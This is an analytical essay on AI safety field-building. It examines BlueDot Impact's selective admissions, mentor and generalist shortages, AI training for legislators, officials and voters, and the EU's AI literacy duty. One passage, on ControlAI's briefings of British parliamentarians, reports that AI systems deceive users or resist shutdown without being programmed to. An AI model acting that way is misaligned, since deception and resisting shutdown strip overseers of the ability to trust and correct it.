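Teichman's interviewees said money doesn't solve the problem because a new researcher needs an experienced one to help choose questions and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. Once the senior researchers have as many people as they can supervise, an organisation with money to spend can hire only people who need little supervision, most of whom are already senior.

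An employer also has to be sure about the people it hires, because a bad hire uses up time it is short of. The strongest evidence is a reference from someone it trusts who has worked with the candidate, which interviewees valued above credentials, interviews and even publications. But a beginner can't get such a reference without first working with an experienced person, and that takes up the time of the same few mentors.

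Fellowships are the main way into this circle, and they face the same limit. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round and 126 (5.7%) received offers. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. If every mentor took twice as many fellows, MATS would still turn away almost nine in ten applicants. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

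A shortage of mentors is not the only reason organisations and fellowships take few people, however. Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's study could have managed more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, either because they see too few good applicants or because they fail to recognise them.

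AI is probably making it harder for beginners. Teichman heard that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than junior ones because they can notice and correct the AI's badly designed code. Juniors often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. In late 2025, organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so the change may come sooner.

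In governance, many technically strong candidates lack a different kind of knowledge, such as which agencies exist, how regulators use their powers or how to work with people on the other side of a political divide. Civil servants already know these things. Interviewees thought people learn them mainly by working in government, and that reading can't replace that experience.

This is good evidence that the field can't employ everyone who wants to join, and that BlueDot's target of 100,000 people by 2030 would need many more supervisors than exist now. It is weaker evidence for keeping courses small. A facilitator on AGI Strategy leads five two-hour discussions with about eight people, or an hour and a quarter of expert time per participant, plus preparation. Supervising a fellow for three months takes far more time. The shortage of mentors is a good reason to be frank with participants about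 their chances of a job, as the taco commenter wanted, but not much of a reason to keep them out of a discussion group.

### The shortage outside research

Nick replied to Barnes that if organisations can't take people on because they lack managers, the field should put its money and effort into finding and training managers.

*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* made a fuller version of this argument two months later. In it, Topaz, agucova and Bates drew on two years of running training programmes and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Many organisations had told them that an advertisement for a research job brings in dozens of qualified applicants, while one for another kind of job often brings in between zero and five, out of hundreds who apply. Qualified applicants had to be committed to the mission, generally competent, and well informed about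 AI safety, which for these jobs meant knowing more than a BlueDot course teaches.

The jobs leaders found hardest to fill included programme managers, recruiters, communications staff, founders, and chiefs of staff, who take work off a senior leader. Topaz and colleagues also listed senior operations people who know a subject such as cybersecurity or policy. They did not name the organisations or give the number of job advertisements behind the comparison.

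They also estimated that only 5 to 10 field-building generalists a year are hired through the field's existing programmes. They based this on two fellowships. Pathfinder is for people who organise university AI safety groups, most of whom still want to become researchers. Astra is longer and has a few places for field-builders. The post doesn't give the number of fellows in each programme or the share who found jobs, so the estimate is an informed guess. It also leaves out people who came by another route, such as a recruiter who moved from a technology company.

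The number is best read as the output of two small programmes. In mid-2026, Kairos, which runs Pathfinder, was hiring for ten roles. It had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again. Filling those roles could have taken a year's supply of people, even on the highest estimate, and Kairos's growth suggests that it was finding many of its staff elsewhere.

Kairos also had an interest in the argument, because the same post announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists that Kairos was starting with Constellation, an AI safety research centre. If most residents get the jobs the organisers hope for, this programme alone could match or exceed the old estimate.

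Other evidence supports the general claim. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026), GovAI invited people who want to work in AI governance without making research their main job. It named operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers as some of the most sought-after. This view is more convincing than a blog post because GovAI is offering fellowship places based on it. Teichman also found growing demand for people who manage projects across organisations and turn research into action.

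Hiring such people could relieve the shortage of mentors. A research manager can keep a junior researcher's project on track, leaving the senior researcher to advise on the science. The job doesn't require a great researcher, but good candidates are especially hard to find. A capable head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Experienced managers may therefore create more of the places that beginners fill.

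Founders add employers to the field. BlueDot Impact has run a week-long incubator for people it finds mainly through its AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety courses. According to *Announcing Incubator Week v2*, participants look for the top experts on a problem at the start of the week, work out what could help, and pitch to BlueDot for funding on Friday. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field is short of founders, and noted that an incubator wants people with credibility, which in AI safety usually comes from a research career.

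It is also uncertain whether a course could find the missing managers. The same author wrote that there are almost no pools of people with field-building experience outside AI safety and effective altruism. A commenter found this astounding. The environmental movement, trade unions and religious movements have been building organisations for decades, and the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has a chapter in every US state.

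Topaz and colleagues took a position between these two. They thought outsiders could do finance, legal work or human resources with little knowledge of AI safety, but that programme managers needed to understand the field well enough to notice opportunities. BlueDot invited two people who had come from outside the field to its 2026 online panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. Joping Chai worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service before managing people and operations at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Yordanos Asmare spent more than a decade in recruiting and operations before joining FAR.AI, another research organisation. Their careers show that the move is possible but not how often it succeeds, since BlueDot chose them because they had made it.

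This supports admitting different people more than admitting a larger number. Jobs outside research already attract hundreds of applicants, but nearly all of them lack something the employer needs, so another thousand like them wouldn't help.

### BlueDot's admission posts of April 2026

In April 2026, BlueDot Impact explained in two blog posts whom it wanted on its courses. Landes wrote the first, on 5 April, about Frontier AI Governance. BlueDot was rejecting about 75% of applicants to that course. Three weeks later, Ang (2026) wrote in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that BlueDot rejected more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy, the course it recommends to newcomers.

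Both posts begin with the people who should go elsewhere. Someone who needs to help a company follow the EU's AI Act or ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation) should take a professional certificate. Someone mainly interested in biased hiring software or measures of fairness should look for a course in AI ethics. Ang also discouraged "passive learners", and advised people who hadn't yet thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to start with The Future of AI, the short course open to anyone.

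BlueDot says it doesn't judge applicants by their CVs alone. It has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications and accepted people with modest job titles who were already active. For AGI Strategy, being active means applying for jobs, going to events, building things, writing, or talking to people in the field. Governance applicants should have already started engaging with the subject and be able to name a gap in their knowledge that the course would fill. A plan to "apply for fellowships" isn't specific enough, and BlueDot sees that phrase in dozens of applications every round.

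The original version of the governance post, which BlueDot Impact (2026) sent out in its blog feed, also required applicants to have taken AGI Strategy or to have an equivalent background. Even graduates of that course could expect rejection if their main next step was another course. BlueDot later removed the passage requiring AGI Strategy or an equivalent, and by November its governance course page stated that no earlier course was necessary, although the revised post still called AGI Strategy a prerequisite.

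The 75% figure makes the governance course look harsher than it is. Landes thought most of the people he turned down were applying to the wrong course. BlueDot Impact (2024) analysed an earlier round of rejections for the governance course and found that 32% of the rejected applicants had misunderstood it. Another 37% had plans for having an effect that were too vague, 17% had plans that were too convoluted, and 6% contradicted themselves.

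If the 32% still held in 2026, BlueDot would have rejected 75 of every 100 applicants, including 24 who had the wrong course in mind. It would have rejected 51 of the other 76, or about two-thirds. If Landes was right that most rejected applicants had the wrong course in mind, the rejection rate for everyone else was even lower.

BlueDot is also much less selective than the fellowships. It rejects many applicants but still taught thousands of people in 2025 and 2026. Someone who took the hiring evidence as a reason to admit few people would think BlueDot admits far too many, even with these rules.

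### A ministry economist applies

Both posts end with the same three questions for applicants to ask themselves. An applicant could be an economist at a finance ministry who has read that AI might change the labour market. She wants to understand it and intends to keep her job.

The first question is whether she is focused on AI in general or on frontier AI, the most capable models, which a handful of companies build. In the same job, she could want to know whether chatbots are making office workers more productive, which is a question about AI in general, or what would happen to income tax receipts when AI can do most office work, which is a question about frontier AI.

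Next, she needs a specific reason to take the course now, since wanting to understand AI is a reason to take it at any time. She would have a better answer if she had to write the chapter on AI for the ministry's next long-term forecast, due in the spring, and didn't know how to judge predictions of rapid progress. She could also name this as the gap in her knowledge that BlueDot asks governance applicants to describe.

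The last question is "Will I act on this fully within six months?" BlueDot seems to have written it for people about to change careers, and "fully" is hard to interpret for anyone else. But the posts don't rule out people who keep their jobs. Ang's examples of taking action include writing and talking to people in the field, and the economist could do both in her current job. If she plans to finish the chapter by spring and brief the officials who set tax policy, she can reasonably answer yes.

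BlueDot's 2024 advice describes two hypothetical lawyers. One works at a bank and wants to make sure it complies with the EU's AI Act. The other works for Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and will soon be responsible for its AI policy. Neither plans to leave their job. BlueDot would reject the first and accept the second, because the second can affect how the companies that build AI behave. An economist whose ministry advises on how to tax or regulate those companies is in a similar position to the second lawyer, but BlueDot would have little reason to accept an economist who forecasts grain prices.

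If her application said only that she "wants to understand AI but will keep her post", she would probably fail the second and third questions and be rejected. If it included the forecast chapter, she might well get in. But she needs to know something about advanced AI already to see which part of her work it affects, and that is partly what she wanted from the course. She could take The Future of AI first, or read the AGI Strategy material by herself, since it is free online, but she would miss the discussions. BlueDot's groups for economists, where she would have fitted best, have most likely stopped.

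She might not even know to hesitate. In December 2026, BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy page advised people who weren't sure whether they fitted to "apply anyway", while Ang's post was meant to help them decide whether applying was worth their time.

### What selection gains and whom it loses

Selective admission most clearly improves the discussions. Six to eight people work through difficult material together, and if two of them haven't done the reading, the others lose a good part of the session. Cambridge's reading group in 2020 failed partly because it mixed newcomers with regulars. BlueDot treats the application as a sample of how someone will take part, which seems fair for a course that consists largely of talking, since a person who writes very little on the form may also say little in the meeting.

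Selection may also make the course more useful to the people who finish it. BlueDot Impact has written that AI safety organisations see its AGI Strategy course as a strong signal of motivation. That signal would be weaker if anyone could join. The effect is probably small, because Teichman's interviewees gave far more weight to a trusted colleague's recommendation than to any credential.

These benefits depend on choosing the right people, and applications are a poor guide to who will do well. MATS (2026) compared the applications of people it had admitted with their mentors' later ratings. In three successive rounds, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. A timed coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors rated them.

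Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, so these figures don't show how well applications separate the strongest candidates from the weakest, though MATS found its scores useful for removing the bottom of the pool. That suggests BlueDot can safely reject applicants who give three-word answers, but that its choices among people who made an effort are less reliable. BlueDot has not published a comparison of the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected, which would show how often it chooses wrongly.

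MATS also concluded that the quality of its fellows depended more on who applied than on how it chose among them. If the same is true of BlueDot, it would gain more from reaching better applicants than from raising its admissions standards again.

Some of the applicants BlueDot turns away have followed the field's advice. Topaz and colleagues describe the usual path for researchers as a BlueDot course followed by a series of training programmes and fellowships. A beginner who writes "apply for fellowships" is describing that path accurately. BlueDot wants a more specific answer, which a student who already has friends in AI safety will find easier to give.

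The six-month limit is hardest on people with other obligations. One person who joined Nick's discussion was trying to change careers while raising small children and working a demanding job, with little time for applications. In governance, changing jobs can also depend on citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels, so a capable and committed official may need longer than six months.

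Selective admission may do the most harm when it turns away the people employers say they can't find. A growing research organisation might need an experienced head of operations from a hospital, who may never have attended an AI safety event or written about AI. BlueDot concluded from its interviews that the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field is a lack of context, which AGI Strategy is supposed to provide. Yet the admission posts favour applicants who are already involved, and Ang would send the hospital manager to The Future of AI first. That would take the manager two hours at most, but someone with a good job and no contacts in the field may not come back to apply.

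## The case for teaching people who will keep their jobs

A shortage of jobs and mentors limits only the people who want to work in AI safety, but most decisions about AI are made by people who don't. Members of parliament vote on rules for AI companies, managers choose which tasks to give to AI, editors judge whether a company's safety claim deserves a headline, and voters choose the politicians. None of them needs a fellowship, so a course that improved their present work wouldn't increase the number of applicants.

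Legislators also have to make decisions about AI now, whether or not they understand it. By mid-2026, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Even if Irving is right that the most important choices depend on a few national leaders, those leaders answer to legislatures and electorates.

### Legislators and officials

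Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff keep coming to him because their bosses want to do something about AI but have given them no other direction. According to Transformer, such people need only enough technical knowledge to know which questions to ask, which answers to distrust, and when a claim that sounds neutral reflects a political stance.

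Nobody needs to be able to train a model to work on AI law, but a few facts about the technology affect what a law should contain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts 140 introductory meetings with British parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026, held on behalf of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. García Martínez also quotes an advocate in Washington who met at least five congressional offices that didn't know existing whistleblower laws leave out AI developers, and so had no reason to propose covering them.

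These are campaigners' recollections, and the surveys are not much better evidence, because they mostly rely on legislators' ratings of themselves. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported a YouGov poll in which only 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. More recently, Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff and found uneven knowledge and significant gaps in awareness of AI governance, according to the IPU, the international association of parliaments. No published survey seems to have tested what legislators know about the risks of advanced AI.

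Some of these professionals have little chance to learn firsthand what current AI can do. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that US Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. Critics quoted in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) thought politicians couldn't grasp how fast AI was changing unless they used it. An hour watching a current system at work may be more useful to a senator than an hour of reading.

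Few legislators could find time for the 25-hour AGI Strategy course. British members of parliament cover every subject that comes before them, often with two to five staff. Existing training for legislators is usually shorter, or goes to their staff instead. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave congressional staff three days of training in August. In South Africa, more than 200 members of parliament attended the training described in Stellenbosch University's *SU Policy Innovation Lab helps equip Parliament for AI* (2026).

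Governments have trained far more civil servants. Apolitical (2026), a company that provides this training, counted nearly 200,000 public servants in Rwanda who had completed a course their government made mandatory, and 100,000 in India who had taken training. At least 76% of the Rwandans were frontline workers, so this was basic training for a whole workforce, and few of them will draft AI laws.

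All of these figures count attendance. No provider appears to have published evidence that officials asked better questions or wrote better rules afterwards, and there seems to be no controlled study of AI training for legislators. The closest is a pilot of a three-hour workshop for lawmakers. Its designers reported that participants understood machine learning and bias better afterwards, but there were only three participants, all young politicians.

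Legislators may need better advisers more than they need lessons. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, its former team of technical experts. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when it closed in the 1990s. One estimate puts the cost of an equivalent today at closer to $100 million. Permanent experts could spend weeks on a bill, far longer than a briefing allows, and would stay on after elections. This looks like the better plan for working out the details of legislation. But legislators would have to fund the office and send it questions, and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that Congress doesn't seem to want to. A short briefing could help by showing members what they are missing.

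The questions also vary widely. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 House roundtable where one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and another about pornographic images made from someone's likeness. A course on catastrophic risk would not help with either concern.

### Staff of ordinary firms and the EU's literacy duty

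An accountant who uses a chatbot needs to know how to check its answers and what to do when something goes wrong. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) divides staff by how they deal with AI. Everyone should know which systems the organisation uses, what can go wrong with them and whom to tell. People whose jobs require AI should also know the limits of the systems they use and how to verify the output. Those who operate high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to notice bias or malfunction and know when to overrule the system.

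Interface calls the European Union the first jurisdiction to make organisations across the whole economy address this. From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that develop or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Commission then proposed making compliance voluntary, but two committees of the European Parliament rejected the proposal in March 2026, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026).

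Since the compromise took effect on 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. The European Union made the change because, according to the preamble to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

The duty applies to firms of any size, even if the only AI they use is a chatbot. Employers must consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. But they needn't buy a certified course, appoint an AI officer or guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, according to *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator advises them to keep records, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if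 it leads to harm. In its earlier guidance, summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, the Commission said national authorities would start enforcing the duty in August 2026.

So the EU accepts that people need to understand AI in the jobs they already have. That supports the general case for teaching them more than it supports BlueDot's courses. A firm could probably comply by running a session on invented answers and data protection that never mentions advanced AI, and BlueDot sends people who want compliance training elsewhere.

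The duty will not produce much evidence about what works, either. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were for students and the general population, and that researchers had checked few of them beyond basic validity. Interface recommends developing a good test before anyone issues certificates, since certificates could otherwise encourage box-ticking and untested courses.

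A course on advanced AI might still matter to a manager who decides how much an AI agent may do without supervision. It might matter even more to a journalist, who must question both companies' safety claims and campaigners' warnings, and whose mistakes reach many readers. No study seems to have measured whether such a course changes the decisions that managers or journalists make.

### Voters

Most people will never write a rule about AI, but they can judge a candidate's position or write to their representative. The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American nonprofit, sums up its approach as knowledge, opinion and voice in its slides for *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026). One of its free workshops drew 67 people. The AI Safety Awareness Foundation, which also holds public workshops, argues that "effective AI policy starts with an educated constituency".

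BlueDot Impact has tried something similar on a small scale. It invited up to 30 people to a free dinner in London so that they could "have a voice in shaping this future". The event included half an hour on AI's abilities and risks and half an hour of discussion.

The Foresight Institute's online course asks people to imagine hopeful futures with AI in detail. elte, who announced it, wanted to bring in newcomers from outside technical fields. *Free distance learning course demystifies the world of AI* describes a University of Bristol course that is not tied to a campaign. It takes about three hours a week for four weeks, involves no mathematics or coding, and covers AI safety alongside bias and environmental impact. Seth Bullock, one of its two leaders, said students were not expected to want to become AI developers.

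It is hard to say how much the public already knows about AI, because here too surveys usually ask people to judge themselves. In a January 2026 survey of 2,010 Australian adults for Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), 49% of men and 30% of women said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in confidence.

People who know more about AI don't necessarily want more regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, found that people who took an interest in AI and looked for information were more aware of the EU's rules, but that support for regulation depended on trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. A course can explain a law fairly easily, but it has much less influence over whether people trust the government to enforce it.

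ControlAI's campaign gives a rough idea of what voters can achieve by speaking up. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to 5 to 10 parliamentarians signing the campaign's statement. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas about half of the meetings with parliamentarians who weren't yet supporters produced a signature. The comparison slightly understates the emails' effect if, as García Martínez thinks, they also made MPs more willing to take a meeting. Still, if the aim is to influence legislation, an hour spent on a legislator probably achieves more than an hour spent on a voter.

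### What information changes

The clearest recent test of a public event on AI risk took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same survey before and after.

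Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the event. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

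People arrived with similar estimates however much they knew, but by the end, those who knew less tended to give higher ones. Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they had the most to learn, or because they were the least able to spot a weak step in the argument. The survey doesn't show which. It had no comparison group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Nobody asked them again a month later, so the new estimates may not have lasted.

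Arguments alone may move people less. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, in a survey of about 570 people, reading arguments for AI risk raised their estimates by 1.3% on average. When the researchers added counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. This summary is machine-written, so the details need checking, but the result fits the Harvard experts better than the Harvard newcomers.

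Studies of lessons about how AI works have had mixed results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, while 133 people in a control group did not. The first group scored 55.2 on a measure of AI literacy and the control group 51.4, a gap of somewhat more than half a standard deviation, but participants were rating their own literacy. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed trainees in a robotics programme who did significantly better on quizzes after each unit but showed no significant gain on two general tests of AI literacy. The first group of trainees had only 13 people, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), interactive tutorials raised scores on three of four topics, and whether they beat ordinary written tutorials depended on the topic.

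Most of this evidence shows only shallow learning and doesn't establish how long it lasts. This suggests that anyone who wants officials to understand AI should meet with them more than once. Only about ten of ControlAI's 150 or so meetings with British parliamentarians were follow-ups.

Experts may need teaching as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Advocates of wide teaching could take that as support, although people who already worry have more reason to read about safety.

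Teaching the public about distant catastrophes does not seem to make people care less about bias and misinformation today, though this is a common fear. Neuroscience News reported a University of Zurich experiment in which awareness of future risks did not reduce concern about present harms.

### Whether teaching draws people into building AGI

There was an early fear that the first course would inspire people to build AGI. Bernardi later called this fear reasonable for its time and conceded that the organisers' answers didn't satisfy everyone. The organisers argued that most applicants wanted to work on safety, but applicants had an obvious reason to say so, and public teaching has no application form. Their argument that ChatGPT had already made AGI famous is stronger, and it applies equally to public talks. The fear is also weaker for professionals who keep their jobs than for the students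 of 2021, since a civil servant who stays in her post isn't going to train a model.

She might, however, conclude that her country should build AGI before its rivals do. The consultancy Engagious tested arguments about AI on Americans for *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), and some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so the worry doesn't have to lead to a race. But a course that explained how powerful AI might become and left out treaties could push an official towards racing. Nobody seems to have studied which conclusion officials draw.

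### Education or advocacy

Many people who teach the public about AI risk want the public to act on it. Wilson defines AI outreach as informing people about the risks with the goal of growing the AI safety movement. ControlAI describes its American work as non-partisan and focused on informing lawmakers, and it has also helped citizens send over 195,000 messages supporting a ban on superintelligence.

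At its British briefings, ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement that calls for binding regulation and mentions the risk of extinction. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, according to lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

García Martínez treats a public stance as a verifiable signal that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. A stance is decent evidence that they care, but poor evidence that they understand. A peer could take one after a single persuasive conversation without being able to explain the argument, while an MP who understood every step and disagreed would count as a failure by this measure. A teacher would want both of them to be able to state the case and the best reply to it.

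Message testing is even further from education. After one round of tests, Engagious replaced an argument with the line that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively than those about extinction. That is useful to a campaigner, but a course that chose its topics this way would teach whatever alarmed people most, even if the evidence for it was weak.

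The organisers can reasonably reply that officials already hear from advocates. lgonza counted 8.7 industry voices for every other voice in meetings about AI with ministers at Britain's science and technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025. ControlAI's listeners at least know what it wants and can take that into account. García Martínez also insists on giving every party the same message.

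Politicians may not want a neutral lesson. One stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what to do about it, saying "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do". A good answer would set out several options, including ones the person giving it opposes.

BlueDot is somewhere between a university and a campaign. Its participants don't have to sign anything, and they can argue with the readings and with each other. But it looks for people who will act on the risks, and it discourages those who only want to learn. Suppose the ministry economist took AGI Strategy, understood the case for alarm, and went back to her forecasts unconvinced. She would have had a good education, but BlueDot would have little reason to count her as a success, because its mission is to build a workforce.

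## Whether a course built to recruit suits general learners

How well BlueDot's courses suit an official who plans to stay in her job depends on what participants read, how they discuss it and what they have to produce at the end.

The four courses in the table range from a short introduction for anyone to a long course for one profession. Only two, The Future of AI and AGI Strategy, were still taking new participants in late 2026.

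| Course | Time | Format | Units | Final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future of AI | 90 minutes | Alone, with demonstrations and written prompts | What AI can do today; what AGI is; how it could change our lives; how to help | An "AI Safety Action Plan" |
| Intro to Transformative AI | 5 days, 3 hours a day | Small group with a facilitator | How AI works; what people are building and why; its promise; its risks; contributing to AI safety | Career reading and next steps |
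| AGI Strategy | 25 hours over 5 days or 5 weeks | About 8 people with a facilitator | The race to AGI; drivers of progress; pathways to harm; strategies; starting to contribute | A personal plan |
| Economics of Transformative AI | 9 weeks, about 5 hours a week, or 5 days | About 5 other economists with a facilitator | Today's AI; projected progress; automation; explosive growth; distribution | A four-week project (nine-week version) |

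Three of the courses end with a unit on what participants could do for AI safety. The economics course, which BlueDot aimed at the narrowest audience, has no such unit.

### Where each course leads

People taking The Future of AI can try AI systems in their browser, and can stop and return later. The opening text, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, moves within a few lines from a 2019 model that managed to write a coherent sentence to OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the hardest in mathematics. Material like this goes out of date quickly. For example, *Unit 1* describes AI as having made "substantial progress" on the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians and AI had proved by the end of November.

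BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI* lists the remaining units, which explain what AGI is and how it might be built, then cover its benefits and three dangers: terrorism, authoritarianism and loss of control over AI systems. At the end, BlueDot suggests that learners help by choosing a career that reduces the risk, campaigning for regulation or giving money, and they then write an action plan. A nurse who wants to stay in nursing could campaign or give money, so the task suits a general learner fairly well if she already agrees that something needs doing. BlueDot wrote the opening for readers who think AI is "clearly the problem of our time".

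Intro to Transformative AI leads much more directly to a job. Its first four units would suit any curious adult with some patience. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, on the benefits of AI, lists 80 minutes of reading, including a discussion paper on AI's capabilities and risks and essays by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have an obvious interest in an optimistic account. The final unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, lists 70 minutes of reading, largely career reviews, a careers guide and the 80,000 Hours job board. A local councillor who had learned a good deal from the first four units would find little for her there. People who wanted more could turn to BlueDot Impact's *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course*, which sorts them into career tracks. Its policy track is for people already in AI policy, researchers who want to move into it, and technical people who want to apply their expertise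 there.

AGI Strategy gives planning about as much time. According to timings shown with BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* from an earlier version, participants spent 35 minutes choosing a focus, an hour studying one area in depth and 70 minutes making a plan, which was nearly all the independent study for one of the five units. They could also write a one-page document and spend up to two more hours on advice. The plan followed a template by Erwan, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*. BlueDot tells applicants they will leave knowing whether technical research, governance, biosecurity or "building something new" fits their skills, but it doesn't list staying in their present job and doing it differently.

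The earlier units have become more useful to someone who only wants to understand the subject. In the older version, participants mapped possible dangers, with optional material on four of them, including pandemics and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. They then studied the layers of defence from BlueDot's 2025 plan. By September 2026, BlueDot had replaced those layers with a unit on competing strategies, including ways to slow AI development. The unit ends with objections to the strategies and then each participant's own assessment of the situation. Weighing objections is good training for an official or a journalist, even one who doesn't want a new job.

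### Economics for people who already know economics

The course for economists begins with two units on AI itself. Economists who have never studied how AI systems work would need these, since the later units depend on how capable the systems might become.

The economics in BlueDot Impact's course starts with automation. *Unit 3* has an hour and a half of required reading, including *The Race between Man and Machine*, a research paper that treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from workers to machines, while new kinds of work create tasks that people do better. The effect on workers depends largely on which happens faster. Someone without training in economics would struggle with the paper, and the course gives them no time to learn the background.

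One calculation explains the idea behind the next unit, on explosive growth. In a common textbook model, output depends on capital raised to the power of one-third and labour raised to the power of two-thirds. Doubling the machines without adding workers then raises output by about 26%, since the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. If AI could do everything workers do, doubling the machines would double the labour too, and output would double. Each round of investment would pay for a larger one, and growth would no longer slow as machines accumulated. An economist can follow this in a minute but may never have had a reason to drop the assumption that machines need workers.

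The course shows economists what their own methods imply if AI becomes far more capable, which introduces them to the concerns of AI safety. It doesn't teach economics itself. *Unit 5*, on distribution, combines economics with those concerns. It requires *Scenarios for the transition to AGI* and *The Intelligence Curse*, the essay Drago co-wrote, but the papers whose titles mention inequality are optional.

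Other courses in this subject teach more economics. Anton Korinek, who leads GovAI's work on economics, made one that anyone can join. According to GovAI's *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course*, people with a background in any social science can follow the first of its six modules, but the rest require advanced study of economics. Coursera's *The Economics of AI* lists a workload of 30 hours and an enrolment of 18,410. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes an intensive course with two lectures of about an hour and a half on most days. BlueDot offered less instruction and more conversation, in a group made up entirely of economists.

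Of the four courses, this one comes closest to professional education for people who will stay in their current jobs. BlueDot Impact still promised to share career opportunities, and it said that some top projects had led to jobs at AI companies and others had directly influenced government policy. An economist at a finance ministry could influence policy without leaving. Participants received a certificate if they attended at least four of the five discussions and submitted a project. They could choose any idea for the project, so the ministry's forecast chapter could well have qualified.

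The groups were hard to get into, though. In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting about 27% of applicants to the economics course, compared with 28% for alignment and 60–70% for the five-day introduction. The five-day version for economists kept the same required papers on automation (BlueDot Impact, *Unit 3*) but left out the four-week project, which was the part most easily adapted to participants' current work.

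### What newcomers need to know

Bernardi's lesson from the Cambridge reading group was "A space for everyone is a space for no-one". Bernardi advised organisers to call events for beginners introductory, state what people must already know, and try to provide something else for those they leave out.

An organisation can still teach more than one audience. BlueDot could follow Bernardi's advice by giving general learners their own groups. A schoolteacher could then take the course without pretending to want a fellowship, and people preparing for research wouldn't have to wait while others learn what AGI means.

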